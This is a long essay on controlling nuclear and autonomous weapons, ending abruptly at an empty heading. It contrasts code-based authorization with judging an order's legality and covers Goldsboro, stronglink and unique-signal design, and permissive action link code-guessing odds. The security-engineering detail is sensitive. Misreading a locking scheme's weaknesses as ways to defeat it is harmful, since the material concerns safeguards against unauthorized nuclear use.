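# Authorization Checks and Legality Judgments in the Control of Weapons

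## What the two kinds of check ask about an order

Armed forces that hold powerful weapons use locks, codes and procedures to prevent unauthorized use. Together these amount to an authorization check, a test of whether an order comes from someone entitled to give it. A person entitled to give orders can still give an unlawful one, so deciding whether to carry out an order also takes a legality judgment, a decision on whether carrying it out would be lawful in the circumstances. A launch code, for example, is good evidence of who sent an order but gives no information about whether the strike is lawful.

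The difference between the two kinds of check matters more now that lawyers have begun to consider weapons that could refuse orders. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard propose that a future "embodied artificial intelligence", an AI that acts through a machine on the battlefield, should be able to refuse human orders that appear manifestly unlawful. Such a machine would have to make legality judgments, whereas the long engineering record of nuclear command consists mostly of authorization checks.

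### The always/never rule

The United States uses engineering and procedures, together called surety, to keep its nuclear weapons safe and secure and to control their use. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, states the aim that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule. Sandia National Laboratories designed much of the control equipment. *Always/Never*, its account of a documentary on the subject, lists accident, equipment failure, human mistake and malicious intent as the things the "never" has to guard against.

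Several measures support the rule. Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that keep a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Missile and submarine crews need a code from outside before they can launch. Under the two-person rule, at least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other. An incorrect act is one that is wrong for the task, such as a maintenance step done out of order. The department uses the term "use control" for the devices and procedures that allow authorized use and block deliberate unauthorized use.

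The rule permits deliberate use that the president has authorized and forbids all other deliberate use. In Sandia's description, a PAL guards against malicious use by an unauthorized person who has got hold of a weapon. A president who orders an unlawful strike is not among the listed dangers, and, read literally, the rule requires the weapon to work in that case. The department's chapter on use control treats law as a source of requirements for presidential control and timely use, but it gives no device or crew the job of testing the order itself against the law of war. Any duty to do that has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from military law.

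### Authentic, authorized and lawful

An order is authentic if it comes from its named sender and nobody has altered it on the way. Authentication proves this. An order is authorized if the sender was entitled to give it. For a legality judgment, an order is lawful if carrying it out would break no law.

An authentic message can lack authority. Staff of the National Security Council, who coordinate policy for the president, often send "guidance" to the military. *Good Governance Paper No. 21*, published by Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, explains that such guidance is a military order if it comes from the president and directs a military duty. If it comes from the staff, including the national security adviser, it is only a suggestion. Proving that the adviser sent the message would not make it an order.

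Authority can also exist without proof. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, the form of an order and the way it reaches the recipient do not matter as long as the recipient can understand it. *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), from the Orders Project, a group that puts service members in touch with military lawyers, reprints the passage. A spoken order from the president could therefore satisfy the manual's rule on form, but a missile crew without the code still could not launch. By convention, possession of a nuclear code is treated as proof of authority because only people with authority are supposed to have the codes. The reliability of that proof depends on how securely the codes are kept.

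### The elements of a lawful order

American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, found none in the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute that governs service members, or in the manual. Courts instead use a list of elements, usually the one the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces gave in *United States v. Deisher* (2005). The order must come from a competent authority, meaning a person legally allowed to give it. It must express a specific mandate to do or not to do a specific act, and it must relate to a military duty. A service member may also challenge an order because it would require an illegal act or conflicts with his or her own statutory or constitutional rights.

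A code bears only on competent authority. Whether an order contains a specific mandate depends on its words, and a correctly coded message may still be too vague to count as an order, as with the manual's example of an exhortation to "obey the law". Whether the order relates to a military duty depends on its purpose, which a code does not show. Under the manual's explanation of Article 90, the offense of disobeying a superior officer, a court may not punish a subordinate for disobeying an order whose sole object is a private end. Whether the order conflicts with the law depends on the act and the facts around it. Even on authority, a code can show that the president sent an order but not whether the president's powers extend to the act.

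*Deisher* shows how much work it can take to judge the other elements, even for an order to stay away from one person. After an altercation between two airmen, an Air Force investigator told one of them three times, in varying words, to have no contact with the other. The defense argued that the order was unclear, that it had no end date, and that it exceeded the investigator's authority because the airman's commanders had not approved it. The trial judge left the order's lawfulness to the panel, the military counterpart of a jury. The appeals court held that lawfulness was a question of law for the judge, and it set aside the conviction for disobeying the order. It declined to decide whether the order was lawful, because that required a judge who could hear the witnesses and resolve the disputed facts.

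In court, authority is one requirement of lawfulness, so an order from someone without the authority to give it is not a lawful order, whatever it demands. Comparing the two checks requires separating authority from lawfulness, much as Maurer separates an order's source from its object. In the table below, "authority" refers to whether the sender may give the order, and "lawfulness" refers to whether the ordered act is legal.

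| | The act is lawful | The act is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| The sender has authority | A commander orders a strike on an ammunition depot far from any civilians. | A president orders soldiers to kill a political rival. |
| The sender lacks authority | A White House adviser tells a unit to make a routine move that the president never ordered. | A rebel officer with no launch authority orders a missile strike on a city. |

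A perfect authorization check would stop the adviser and the rebel officer, but it would allow the order to kill a rival. Ghiotto (2025) discusses the last order using Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who sends the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to do the killing. Ghiotto argues that the military should disobey the order if it is unlawful, but that its members currently lack the tools to determine whether it is. Even for an order this extreme, the president could claim a constitutional power of his own or one delegated by Congress, which would give the order a "gloss of lawfulness".

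Real cases can be harder to judge. In 2025 the United States carried out at least 35 strikes on boats that it accused of smuggling drugs. Maurer reports that most expert commentators concluded the strikes were illegal. Yet the order reaches a drone operator through the chain of command, relates to a military mission and violates none of the operator's rights. Maurer finds nothing in the manual's description of a superior's order that would mark it as unlawful. A service member without legal training cannot easily tell whether the strikes exceed the president's constitutional powers or break federal murder statutes. A legality judgment is still narrower than a moral one, because under the manual, conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

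Whoever receives an order can make two kinds of error. Wrongful compliance is carrying out an order that should have been refused, and false refusal is refusing an order that was lawful and properly given. The always/never rule guards against both, but only with respect to authority. A weapon that works for a thief violates the "never" half, and one that stays locked after a valid presidential order violates the "always" half. The rule gives no guidance on whether an order is lawful, and its "always" half can require wrongful compliance. Military law balances the two errors differently. A court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and the subordinate disobeys at his or her peril, unless the order is patently illegal, such as one to commit a crime. The Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals restated this in *United States v. Hayes* (2025).

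### How the law treats an attack

The main legal limits on an order to attack come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. Distinction requires the parties to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that this rule is binding custom in both international and internal conflicts. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid, or at least minimize, incidental harm to civilians.

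Commanders apply these rules with incomplete knowledge, and the law allows for that. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on attacks, it declared that commanders have to decide on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text as *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. Australia's declaration, in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, is nearly the same but omits "reasonably".

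The United States never joined the protocol, but its Law of War Manual requires decisions to be made in good faith on the information available at the time. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) sets out this requirement. A commentary in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series from the Lieber Institute at West Point notes that the American text lacks the word "reasonably". The practical difference is probably small. Voss reads the 2023 revision as requiring an assessment to be reasonable as well as honest, and the manual obliges commanders to take feasible steps to verify a target. Under either wording, an attack is judged on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time, not on what investigators find afterwards.

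Since 2023 the American manual has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. According to the manual, as quoted in a second Lieber Institute commentary, commanders may still lawfully attack with some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the time and resources for learning more, the danger to civilians from a mistake, the danger to friendly forces and the value of the attack. Voss doubts that anyone could set specific levels of acceptable doubt before an operation begins.

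The legality of a strike therefore depends heavily on intelligence. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, a reasonable decision on a target's status, proportionality or precautions requires a fair evaluation of the evidence, including how credible the sources are, what remains uncertain and what other explanations are possible. A strike order does not have to include any of this information.

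### The warehouse

Suppose an automated launcher receives an order to strike a warehouse where the enemy keeps a small stock of ammunition. The order gives the coordinates, the time and the weapon, and carries a valid code from the commander in charge. The launcher's sensors show a closed building, a loading yard and two parked trucks.

In one version of the case, the commander has a report from a source with a good record that several dozen families are sheltering in the building. The ammunition stock is so small that the civilian deaths she must expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying it. She sends the order anyway, and the strike is unlawful. In the other version, she has no such report. She has taken the precautions available to her, no information reasonably available to her suggests that civilians are inside, and she believes in good faith that the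 building holds only ammunition. On that information the strike is lawful, even if families turn out to have been inside.

The message, including its code, and the sensor record are identical in both versions. The building may be identical too. Families may be inside in both cases or, if the report was mistaken, in neither. One strike is lawful and the other unlawful because the commander has different information in each case.

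The launcher's authorization check correctly passes the order in both cases, because the commander has the authority in both. A legality judgment should differ between the two cases, but a machine that has only the message and the sensor record cannot tell them apart. Firing is wrongful compliance if the commander has the report, and refusing is a false refusal if she does not.

Better sensors would help with some warehouses. A thermal camera that detected dozens of people would give the machine grounds to hold fire, though it might miss families in a basement. Grimal and Pollard would have their machine continuously assess proportionality and verify the target. That would catch the unlawful order here only if the machine received the report. Someone could send the intelligence file with every order, but the machine would then have to weigh evidence instead of checking a message. It would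 also depend on the commander whose order it might have to refuse to supply that evidence, and a commander willing to ignore the report could leave it out.

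## How nuclear weapons are guarded against accidental detonation

The "never" half of the always/never rule covers accidents, among other dangers. One of the most serious accidents happened on January 24, 1961, when the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed in flight and the aircraft broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two nuclear bombs separated from it somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 feet, but neither exploded. One fell free and broke apart on impact, while the other came down under its parachute with little damage.

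The bomb with the parachute had come close to detonating. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that Weaver quotes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth was the ready/safe switch, which a crew turns to "ready" to arm the bomb. It was still on "safe" and kept the firing signal from the explosives. Jones concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. He did not think the switch should be trusted that much, because shorted wires and human error had already caused several weapons to fly with it enabled.

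Jones's memo is one engineer's interpretation, written eight years after the accident, and the official account is much less detailed. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, could print only the official paragraph because anything further was still classified. Stevens, who managed Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968, adds that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to such an accident, and the kits were waiting for the Air Force to install them. After Goldsboro, bombs of that type stayed in storage until they had the modification.

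### Why an accidental drop looked like an attack

Early nuclear weapons were safe in a crash because crews kept the nuclear material out of the weapon until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which contain the nuclear material at all times. Safety then depended on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators.

The Goldsboro accident exposed the weakness of those switches. A small motor turned the ready/safe switch when the aircraft supplied 28 volts, but in a crash a loose or shorted wire could supply the same voltage. Other switches, called environmental sensing devices, closed when they detected the acceleration or air pressure of a drop, and a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating bomber goes through those conditions too. Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that intentional and accidental drops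 create essentially the same environment, so better sensors could not have told them apart.

The automated launcher at the warehouse had a similar problem, since its inputs were identical in the lawful and the unlawful case. Engineers could fix the problem for the bomb by adding an input that a person would have to supply on purpose and that an accident was very unlikely to produce.

Between 1969 and 1972 Sandia heated and burned circuit board materials to learn how they fail in a fire. Stevens reports that, within a certain range of temperatures and times, every combination of circuit board and plastic coating tested could be expected to short because the plastic charred and began to conduct. A circuit diagram was therefore a poor guide to where current would flow after a fire. Designers had previously assumed that soldered joints would separate in a fire, or that a short circuit to ground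 would leave the weapon a dud. Sandia filled a "burned board room" with the results to persuade its managers and visiting defense officials.

### The one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million requirements

Until 1968, officials had no agreed measure of how safe a weapon ought to be. According to Weaver, some agencies calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion assuming an accident had already happened, while others also counted the small chance of the accident itself. Often nobody could tell whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or the weapon's lifetime. Carl Walske, the assistant to the secretary of defense for atomic energy, settled the matter that year with a letter that gave numerical limits. The Department of Defense handbook states the two main limits as follows.

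| Environment | The limit applies until the weapon receives | Highest permitted probability of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | the enabling input signals and the arming signal | one in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal | the enabling input signals | one in a million per credible accident or exposure to an abnormal environment |

Normal environments are the conditions that planners expect in storage, transport and wartime use. Abnormal environments include aircraft crashes, fires, lightning strikes and bullet impacts. In these, the weapon no longer has to work, but it must stay safe. If an accident sets off the weapon's conventional explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

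The limit for abnormal environments takes the accident as given, so a designer gets no credit for the fact that bombers seldom crash.

These figures are design requirements, and nobody has measured them as rates. Donnell counts 32 accidents in more than 60 years, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. That is far too few accidents to confirm a rate of one in a million, and many of them involved older weapons with different safety devices.

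The requirements cover accidents but not deliberate misuse. Both limits apply only until the enabling signals arrive, so they do not limit what happens after someone deliberately sends those signals. Walske's original wording was even narrower and referred to detonations caused by component malfunctions. Coded locks are meant to prevent unauthorized use, and Sandia has always insisted on separate hardware for the two purposes. According to Stevens, this is because a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, while a coded lock should open soon after authorization so that the weapon is ready.

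### Barriers, stronglinks and weaklinks

Sandia's engineers developed a new design in the years after Walske's letter. It was called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety and was based on the principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Isolation means separating the parts needed for a nuclear detonation from any energy that could operate them. Engineers place those parts in an exclusion region, a space inside a barrier that keeps out lightning, power surges and stray current. The barrier forms a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that blocks outside electrical fields.

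A complete barrier would keep the weapon from ever working, so the barrier needs a gateway, called a stronglink. This rugged switch blocks the path into the exclusion region until it receives the right signal. Designers build it to withstand shock, heat and high voltage, and to stay in its safe state if an accident damages it.

The principle of incompatibility requires that signal to use energy or information that an accident is very unlikely to duplicate. The 28 volts that turned the old ready/safe switch did not meet this requirement, because many other wires in the aircraft also carried 28 volts. The new design uses a long pattern of pulses, known as the unique signal.

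Inoperability deals with accidents too severe for any barrier. Burning jet fuel can eventually weaken or melt even exotic alloys. Designers therefore include a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails permanently under conditions the barrier and stronglink can still survive. In a typical thermal weaklink, a key material melts at a known temperature well below the point where the barrier fails.

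In a fuel fire, the parts should fail in a fixed order. At first, the barrier and the stronglink keep stray current away from the detonators. As the weapon heats up, the material in the weaklink melts and the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear detonation. The barrier may fail later and current may reach the exclusion region, but by then it cannot cause a nuclear detonation. Sandia uses the term "assured safety" for a design in which isolation lasts until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable.

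Modern requirements call for two stronglinks in each firing set, with different unique signals. One responds to human intent. Its pattern must not be stored anywhere in the weapon, so an operator has to enter it. The other responds to trajectory, and its pattern often comes from a device that first checks whether the weapon is following its expected path. A fall like the one at Goldsboro might reproduce parts of a normal flight, but it would not supply the operator's pattern.

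### The unique signal

Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, describe the signal as a sequence of 24 events, each of type A or B, which might be a short and a long voltage pulse. Steel teeth inside the stronglink encode the correct pattern. The mechanism checks each event as it arrives, moving forward one step if the event is correct and locking in the safe position if it is wrong. Spray and Cooper compare this to a maze in which the traveler cannot turn back, even from a dead end.

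The standard device allows only one try. An earlier stronglink could reset itself, which gave a persistent electrical fault many chances to produce the correct pattern by chance. Its designers assumed that such a fault might go uncorrected for 30 days, so they lengthened the pattern to 47 events.

The signal pattern is usually neither secret nor changeable. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper 2002), a report cleared for unlimited release, prints two patterns that Sandia developed for modern stronglinks. Secrecy would not help prevent accidents, because publishing a pattern does not make a fire or a broken wire more likely to produce it. The signal is good evidence that a person meant to arm the weapon, but it does not show whether that person had the authority to do so.

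If each of the 24 events were an independent, fair coin toss, the probability of an accident producing the pattern by chance would be (1/2)²⁴, or about one in 16.8 million. Spray and Cooper warn against relying on that figure.

### Why the simple probability is misleading

The coin-toss calculation assumes that A and B are equally likely and that no event affects another. Either assumption can fail in a damaged aircraft. The layout of a cable or circuit board, the choice of materials and the programming of a computer can all make some pulses more likely than others, and no one can identify all of these biases in advance.

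A fault may produce As and Bs with unequal chances. Suppose the correct pattern were 23 As followed by one B. If the chance of an A is p, the chance of the whole pattern is p²³(1 − p). This is again one in 16.8 million when p is one half, but it rises to about one in 64 if a fault produces an A 23 times out of 24. A pattern with 12 As and 12 Bs avoids this problem. Its chance is p¹²(1 − p)¹², which is largest when p is one half, so a bias toward either type makes a match less likely.

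Dependence between pulses is harder to deal with. A pattern that alternates between A and B has equal numbers of each, but Spray and Cooper point out that a live wire swinging back and forth between two contacts could generate it. If the first pulse was right, the other 23 would be too. Designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that AA, AB, BA and BB occur as close to equally often as possible. For a pattern with six AA, six AB, five BA and six BB pairs, Spray and Cooper's formula gives a worst-case probability of about one in 8 million that the remaining pulses will be right once the first one is, provided that each pulse depends at most on the one before it.

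Cooper uses two short patterns to show how large the effect of dependence between pulses can be. The first, ABCD, uses four types of pulse, and the second, ABBBABAA, uses two. Random pulses would match either pattern one time in 256. But a fault that always sends B after A, C after B and D after C will produce the first pattern whenever it begins with A, which is one time in four. In the second pattern, an A is followed sometimes by another A and sometimes by a B, so a fault in which each pulse depends on the one before would match it at most one time in 216. This is the main reason for using only two types of pulse.

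Even balanced pairs do not protect against a fault that repeats over a longer cycle. The sequence ABBA, repeated six times, has balanced types and balanced pairs, but it repeats every four events. Sandia's rules therefore also exclude periodic and symmetrical patterns and any run of more than four identical events. These rules come from engineering experience with how things fail and offer no mathematical guarantee.

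The equipment between the operator and the stronglink can also make the events depend on one another. If an aircraft computer held all 24 events in its memory, a single mistaken instruction could send the complete pattern, and the calculation for 24 separate accidents would no longer apply. Spray and Cooper therefore require the equipment to carry one event at a time, treat every event alike and store no information about the correct pattern. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* calls a probability estimate for accidental generation of the pattern "deceptive", because the estimate depends on other traffic on the communication channel and analysts often neglect dependence.

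An accident could also get past the stronglink without producing the pattern. A crash might break the switch in a dangerous way, or current might find a path around it. Cooper therefore treats the chance of a match as only one part of the total risk, which is at least as large as its largest part.

The choice of 24 events allows for much of this uncertainty. Sandia wanted each safety subsystem to fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000 to one in 10,000, with the signal contributing almost nothing to that failure rate. Spray and Cooper allow for hidden weaknesses that make a match up to a thousand times more likely than the simple figure. That would raise the probability to about one in 17,000, still below the stricter target. They acknowledge that the choice of 24 rests partly on engineering judgment.

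### Independence

Sandia's engineers decided that no single safety device could keep the chance of detonation below the limit of one in a million per accident. They settled on two subsystems, each of which would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the failures are independent, so that one doesn't make the other more likely, the chance that both subsystems fail in an accident is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

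The result is very sensitive to that condition. Suppose each subsystem fails in one accident in 1,000, but when the first fails, the second also fails one time in ten. Both would then fail in one accident in 10,000, a hundred times the permitted rate.

Giving each stronglink its own pattern removes one common cause of failure. If both used the same pattern, a fault that produced it for one could also send it to the other through a stray connection. Sandia therefore keeps any sequences that two patterns share as short as possible. The hardware is harder to separate because both subsystems sit in the same weapon and go through the same fire or impact. Weaver cautions that true independence gets harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

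### The argument from physical properties

Donnell states that it is impossible to "test-in" safety. Tests that reproduce severe accidents destroy the hardware and cost too much, and the facilities for some of them do not exist. Even with unlimited money, no number of tests would be enough, because engineers cannot list every accident that a weapon might meet. (The limits of statistical testing matter again when the question is whether anyone could promise "never" for unlawful use.)

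Calculation alone was no more promising. In the late 1960s military contractors put the chance of some failures at one in ten billion or less, but Stevens observes that no accident data could support such numbers. His department tried to list every way a weapon's electrical system could fail dangerously. To keep the work unclassified, the staff drew up the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switches like those of an early nuclear weapon, and named the project HOTPOINT. Sandia's fastest scientific computer found far too many failure paths for anyone to examine.

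In 1969 Stevens set a guideline that the new design should not depend on probabilistic arguments. The engineers began asking whether the system would behave in a fire as they had predicted, rather than how it would behave. Stevens wanted to be able to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would respond, and invite skeptics to prove him wrong.

The predictions rest on what Donnell calls first principles of physics and chemistry, such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength. For the thermal weaklink, the argument has three premises. The weapon cannot produce a nuclear detonation without a certain part. A material in that part melts at a known temperature. The barrier and the stronglink survive to a higher temperature. If all three are true and the parts heat up together, the weapon becomes inoperable before isolation fails. Engineers can predict this without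 knowing what started the fire, how much fuel was burning or which wires had shorted.

This is a much stronger argument than a record of accidents without a detonation, because it also applies to accidents that have not happened yet. Its weakest premise is that the parts heat up together. A fire on one side of the weapon could damage the barrier before the heat reached a weaklink on the other side. The Department of Defense handbook says that weaklinks should ideally sit next to the stronglink so that both are exposed to the same conditions. Melting points alone cannot show how heat spreads through a particular weapon, so the laboratories still study this with computer models and physical tests. They must also ensure that each part contains the intended material, so Sandia places special controls on the manufacture of safety-critical parts and takes samples from the stockpile.

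The order in which parts fail does not yield a probability either. Weaver claims that a properly built design meets Walske's limits in any type of accident. But to arrive at one in a million, engineers must still assign each subsystem a figure such as one in a thousand and defend the assumption that the two fail independently. The physical argument gives good reason to expect the weapon to fail safely, but the exact figure depends on engineering judgment.

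The argument also applies only to devices that are installed and in use. The B61-5 bomb belonged to the first family of weapons with the new safety hardware, and the Air Force kept some on alert in Europe under F-4 fighters. The aging F-4 could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to enter it on the ground, as late as was practical. Instead, the Air Force had crews use a bypass switch on the bomb's case during loading, so the bombs were on peacetime alert without one of their two safety features against nuclear detonation. Weaver reports that only half of American nuclear weapons had the new design in 1990, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers first recommended it.

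## How permissive action links keep out people without the code

The unique signal shows intent but not authority. Permissive action links check for authority by requiring a secret code. The Kennedy administration first ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, many of which were on allied bases and some on allied aircraft.

### American weapons on allied soil

In the 1950s the United States feared a massive Soviet armored invasion of Western Europe but could not keep a large enough army there to stop one, for political reasons. It relied on nuclear weapons instead and placed many of them with its NATO allies. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, traces the policy in his lecture slides, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin 2004). By law only the president could authorize the use of these weapons, but it was unclear how well American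 custodians could prevent an ally from using one.

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, toured NATO countries in late 1960. The committee later asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to a briefing reprinted by OpEdNews. Kennedy also wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. He and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for locks were under way. The committee and Kennedy were asking about legal control of the weapons, not whether a particular strike would be lawful.

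The technology came from work on safety. Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had invented a switch for demolition charges. Soldiers put these charges in place by hand, so an environmental sensor has no distinctive flight or fall to detect. Wilkes's switch instead closed when it received a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Stevens calls the series a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense". In 1960, two Sandia engineers described the switch to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory. Agnew then went on the committee's tour as its scientific adviser. When he returned, he suggested that a coded switch could also keep a weapon locked until its custodians received permission to use it.

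Three high-level committees studied the idea in 1961 and early 1962, and some of their studies recommended no lock because they found guards and procedures sufficient. A task force under retired Air Force General Earle Partridge wanted the lock developed quickly. A summary of its findings, published by the National Security Archive, describes a combination lock and says custodians would receive the combination only when firing was authorized. The task force also feared that communications in Europe were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use. A lock that depended on a message from headquarters could make that problem worse.

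### National Security Action Memorandum 160

On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. He gave the order in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The narrowest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert, at a cost of $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the broadest, which also covered weapons based in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters. Wiesner expected it to cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964.

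Wiesner listed four things a lock might be meant to do:

- stop a single "psychotic" individual from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in combat
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force

He thought existing measures already dealt in part with the danger from a lone individual. The available lock would add "probably decisive" protection against that danger and deter unauthorized use by troops. It could not fully protect a seized weapon, because that protection would require further development. He did not review the legal and political requirements.

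Wiesner also answered the objection that a lock might stop a weapon from working when it was needed. The device was simple, and he believed there was general agreement that it would not make the weapon itself less reliable. The weapon would still be unusable if the number failed to arrive from headquarters, which he called a problem of communication and management. To address this, any level of command could hold the number, and in an emergency it could go to the American custodian in the field. That would return the weapon to its existing state of readiness, but also to its existing state of control. The lock could therefore provide strong central control or very little, depending on who held the number.

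### Military resistance

Stevens reports that the armed services insisted on changing the name "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link", a reference to the dispute between civilian and military interests. Some officers thought the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had forced hardware on them that made their weapons less reliable. The complaint about reliability had some basis, because the batteries and chargers did develop problems, and Sandia sent engineers to Europe to help fix them.

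Bellovin writes that the services opposed the lock because they resented the suggestion that American troops could not be trusted and feared it would make the weapons less reliable. In a later message, *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin 2025), he adds that senior generals disliked Kennedy and saw the order as a sign of his distrust. The generals came to accept the lock because it also let them place short-range weapons near the front line with less risk that Soviet troops would overrun the position and use them.

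The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the program that status in March 1963, but installation was slow. According to Bellovin's slides, some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no permissive action link in 1974, and half of the links in service in 1981 were still mechanical combination locks.

### How the lock works

The Department of Defense counts a lock as a permissive action link whether it is built into a nuclear weapon system or attached to it. When the president authorizes use, custodians receive the code from higher authority and enter it. If the code is correct, the lock stops blocking the arming process. The weapon must still receive the unique signal and follow the expected trajectory before it can detonate.

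Successive versions of the permissive action link used longer codes and stricter limits on attempts to enter them. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists four-digit switches in categories A and B, six-digit switches in C and D, and a twelve-digit switch in F. Later B models and all C, D and F models lock the user out after a limited number of attempts.

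Categories D and F accept more than one code, and the department reports that most modern PALs contain a "multiple-code coded switch". Bellovin explains that different codes can arm different groups of weapons, so headquarters can release one group and leave the rest locked. Other codes disarm a weapon, test the lock or change its codes.

In *The secret code is 00000000*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin (2004) says the PAL is inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier. A lock there stays with the bomb even if someone removes the bomb from its missile or aircraft. The PAL's inner workings remain secret, and Bellovin said he knew nothing definite about them even after years of archival research.

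### The odds of guessing a code

Suppose the people who issue a code choose it at random from N possibilities, and the lock allows k attempts. An intruder who knows nothing about the code and never repeats a guess misses on the first attempt with probability (N − 1)/N. If that guess fails, the second misses with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions cancels most of the terms and leaves (N − k)/N as the chance of missing every time, so the chance of guessing the code is k/N.

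The published descriptions do not give the number of attempts allowed, so the limits of three and ten below are only examples.

| Length of code | Possible codes | Chance of success in 3 attempts | Chance of success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 digits | 1 million | about 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | about 1 in 330 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

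Each extra digit makes a correct guess ten times less likely, but accepting several codes makes one more likely. If five different codes would unlock a six-digit switch, ten attempts would succeed about one time in 20,000 instead of one in 100,000.

This calculation is more dependable than the coin-toss figure for the unique signal, which a biased fault could make wrong. The issuers choose the code at random, so the odds are the same whichever numbers the intruder tries. The calculation no longer holds if the issuers choose something memorable, such as a date or a repeated digit, or if the intruder has learned part of the code.

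A limit on attempts can also lock out an authorized crew. Suppose a crew working under stress mistypes the code one time in 20, and each mistake is independent. With three attempts, it would be locked out once in 8,000 occasions. Allowing ten attempts would reduce that to about once in 10 trillion, but would also give an intruder ten guesses. Extra attempts would not help a crew that had received the wrong code.

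### What the lock assumes

Because a correct code counts as proof of authority, a PAL protects a weapon only if the person who has the code is authorized to use it. Separate measures, including the president's identity code and the procedures of launch crews, are supposed to ensure this before the code is released. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president has authorized anything. The article argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that conflicts with tight control.

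The code must also stay secret, which is harder the more people need it. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, noted that the designers had to know where in the chain of command the code would be held. A code held only in Washington is easier to protect, but a broken communications link could leave a unit at the front with useless weapons. Letting the unit's own officers hold the code removes that risk, but it also removes much of the protection. Bellovin describes the modern codes as "moderately widely distributed", although in encrypted form.

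The third assumption is that help arrives in time. The department's security standard is first to deny unauthorized people access to a weapon and, if that fails, to regain control of it immediately. Physical barriers and guards slow an intruder down so that more troops can reach the site, and the use control program includes measures for recovering a stolen weapon. The lock is one part of a plan that does not leave a stolen weapon with the thief indefinitely.

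Some weapons have further protection. A command disablement system lets a person make a warhead inoperable without a violent explosion. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. This serves the purpose that Wiesner thought the 1962 lock could not fully achieve. Neither system is fitted to every weapon, and the department states that the same is true of use control features in general. The outside codes that missile and submarine crews need are part of a separate arrangement, "system coded control", which also covers strategic bombers.

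### The eight zeros

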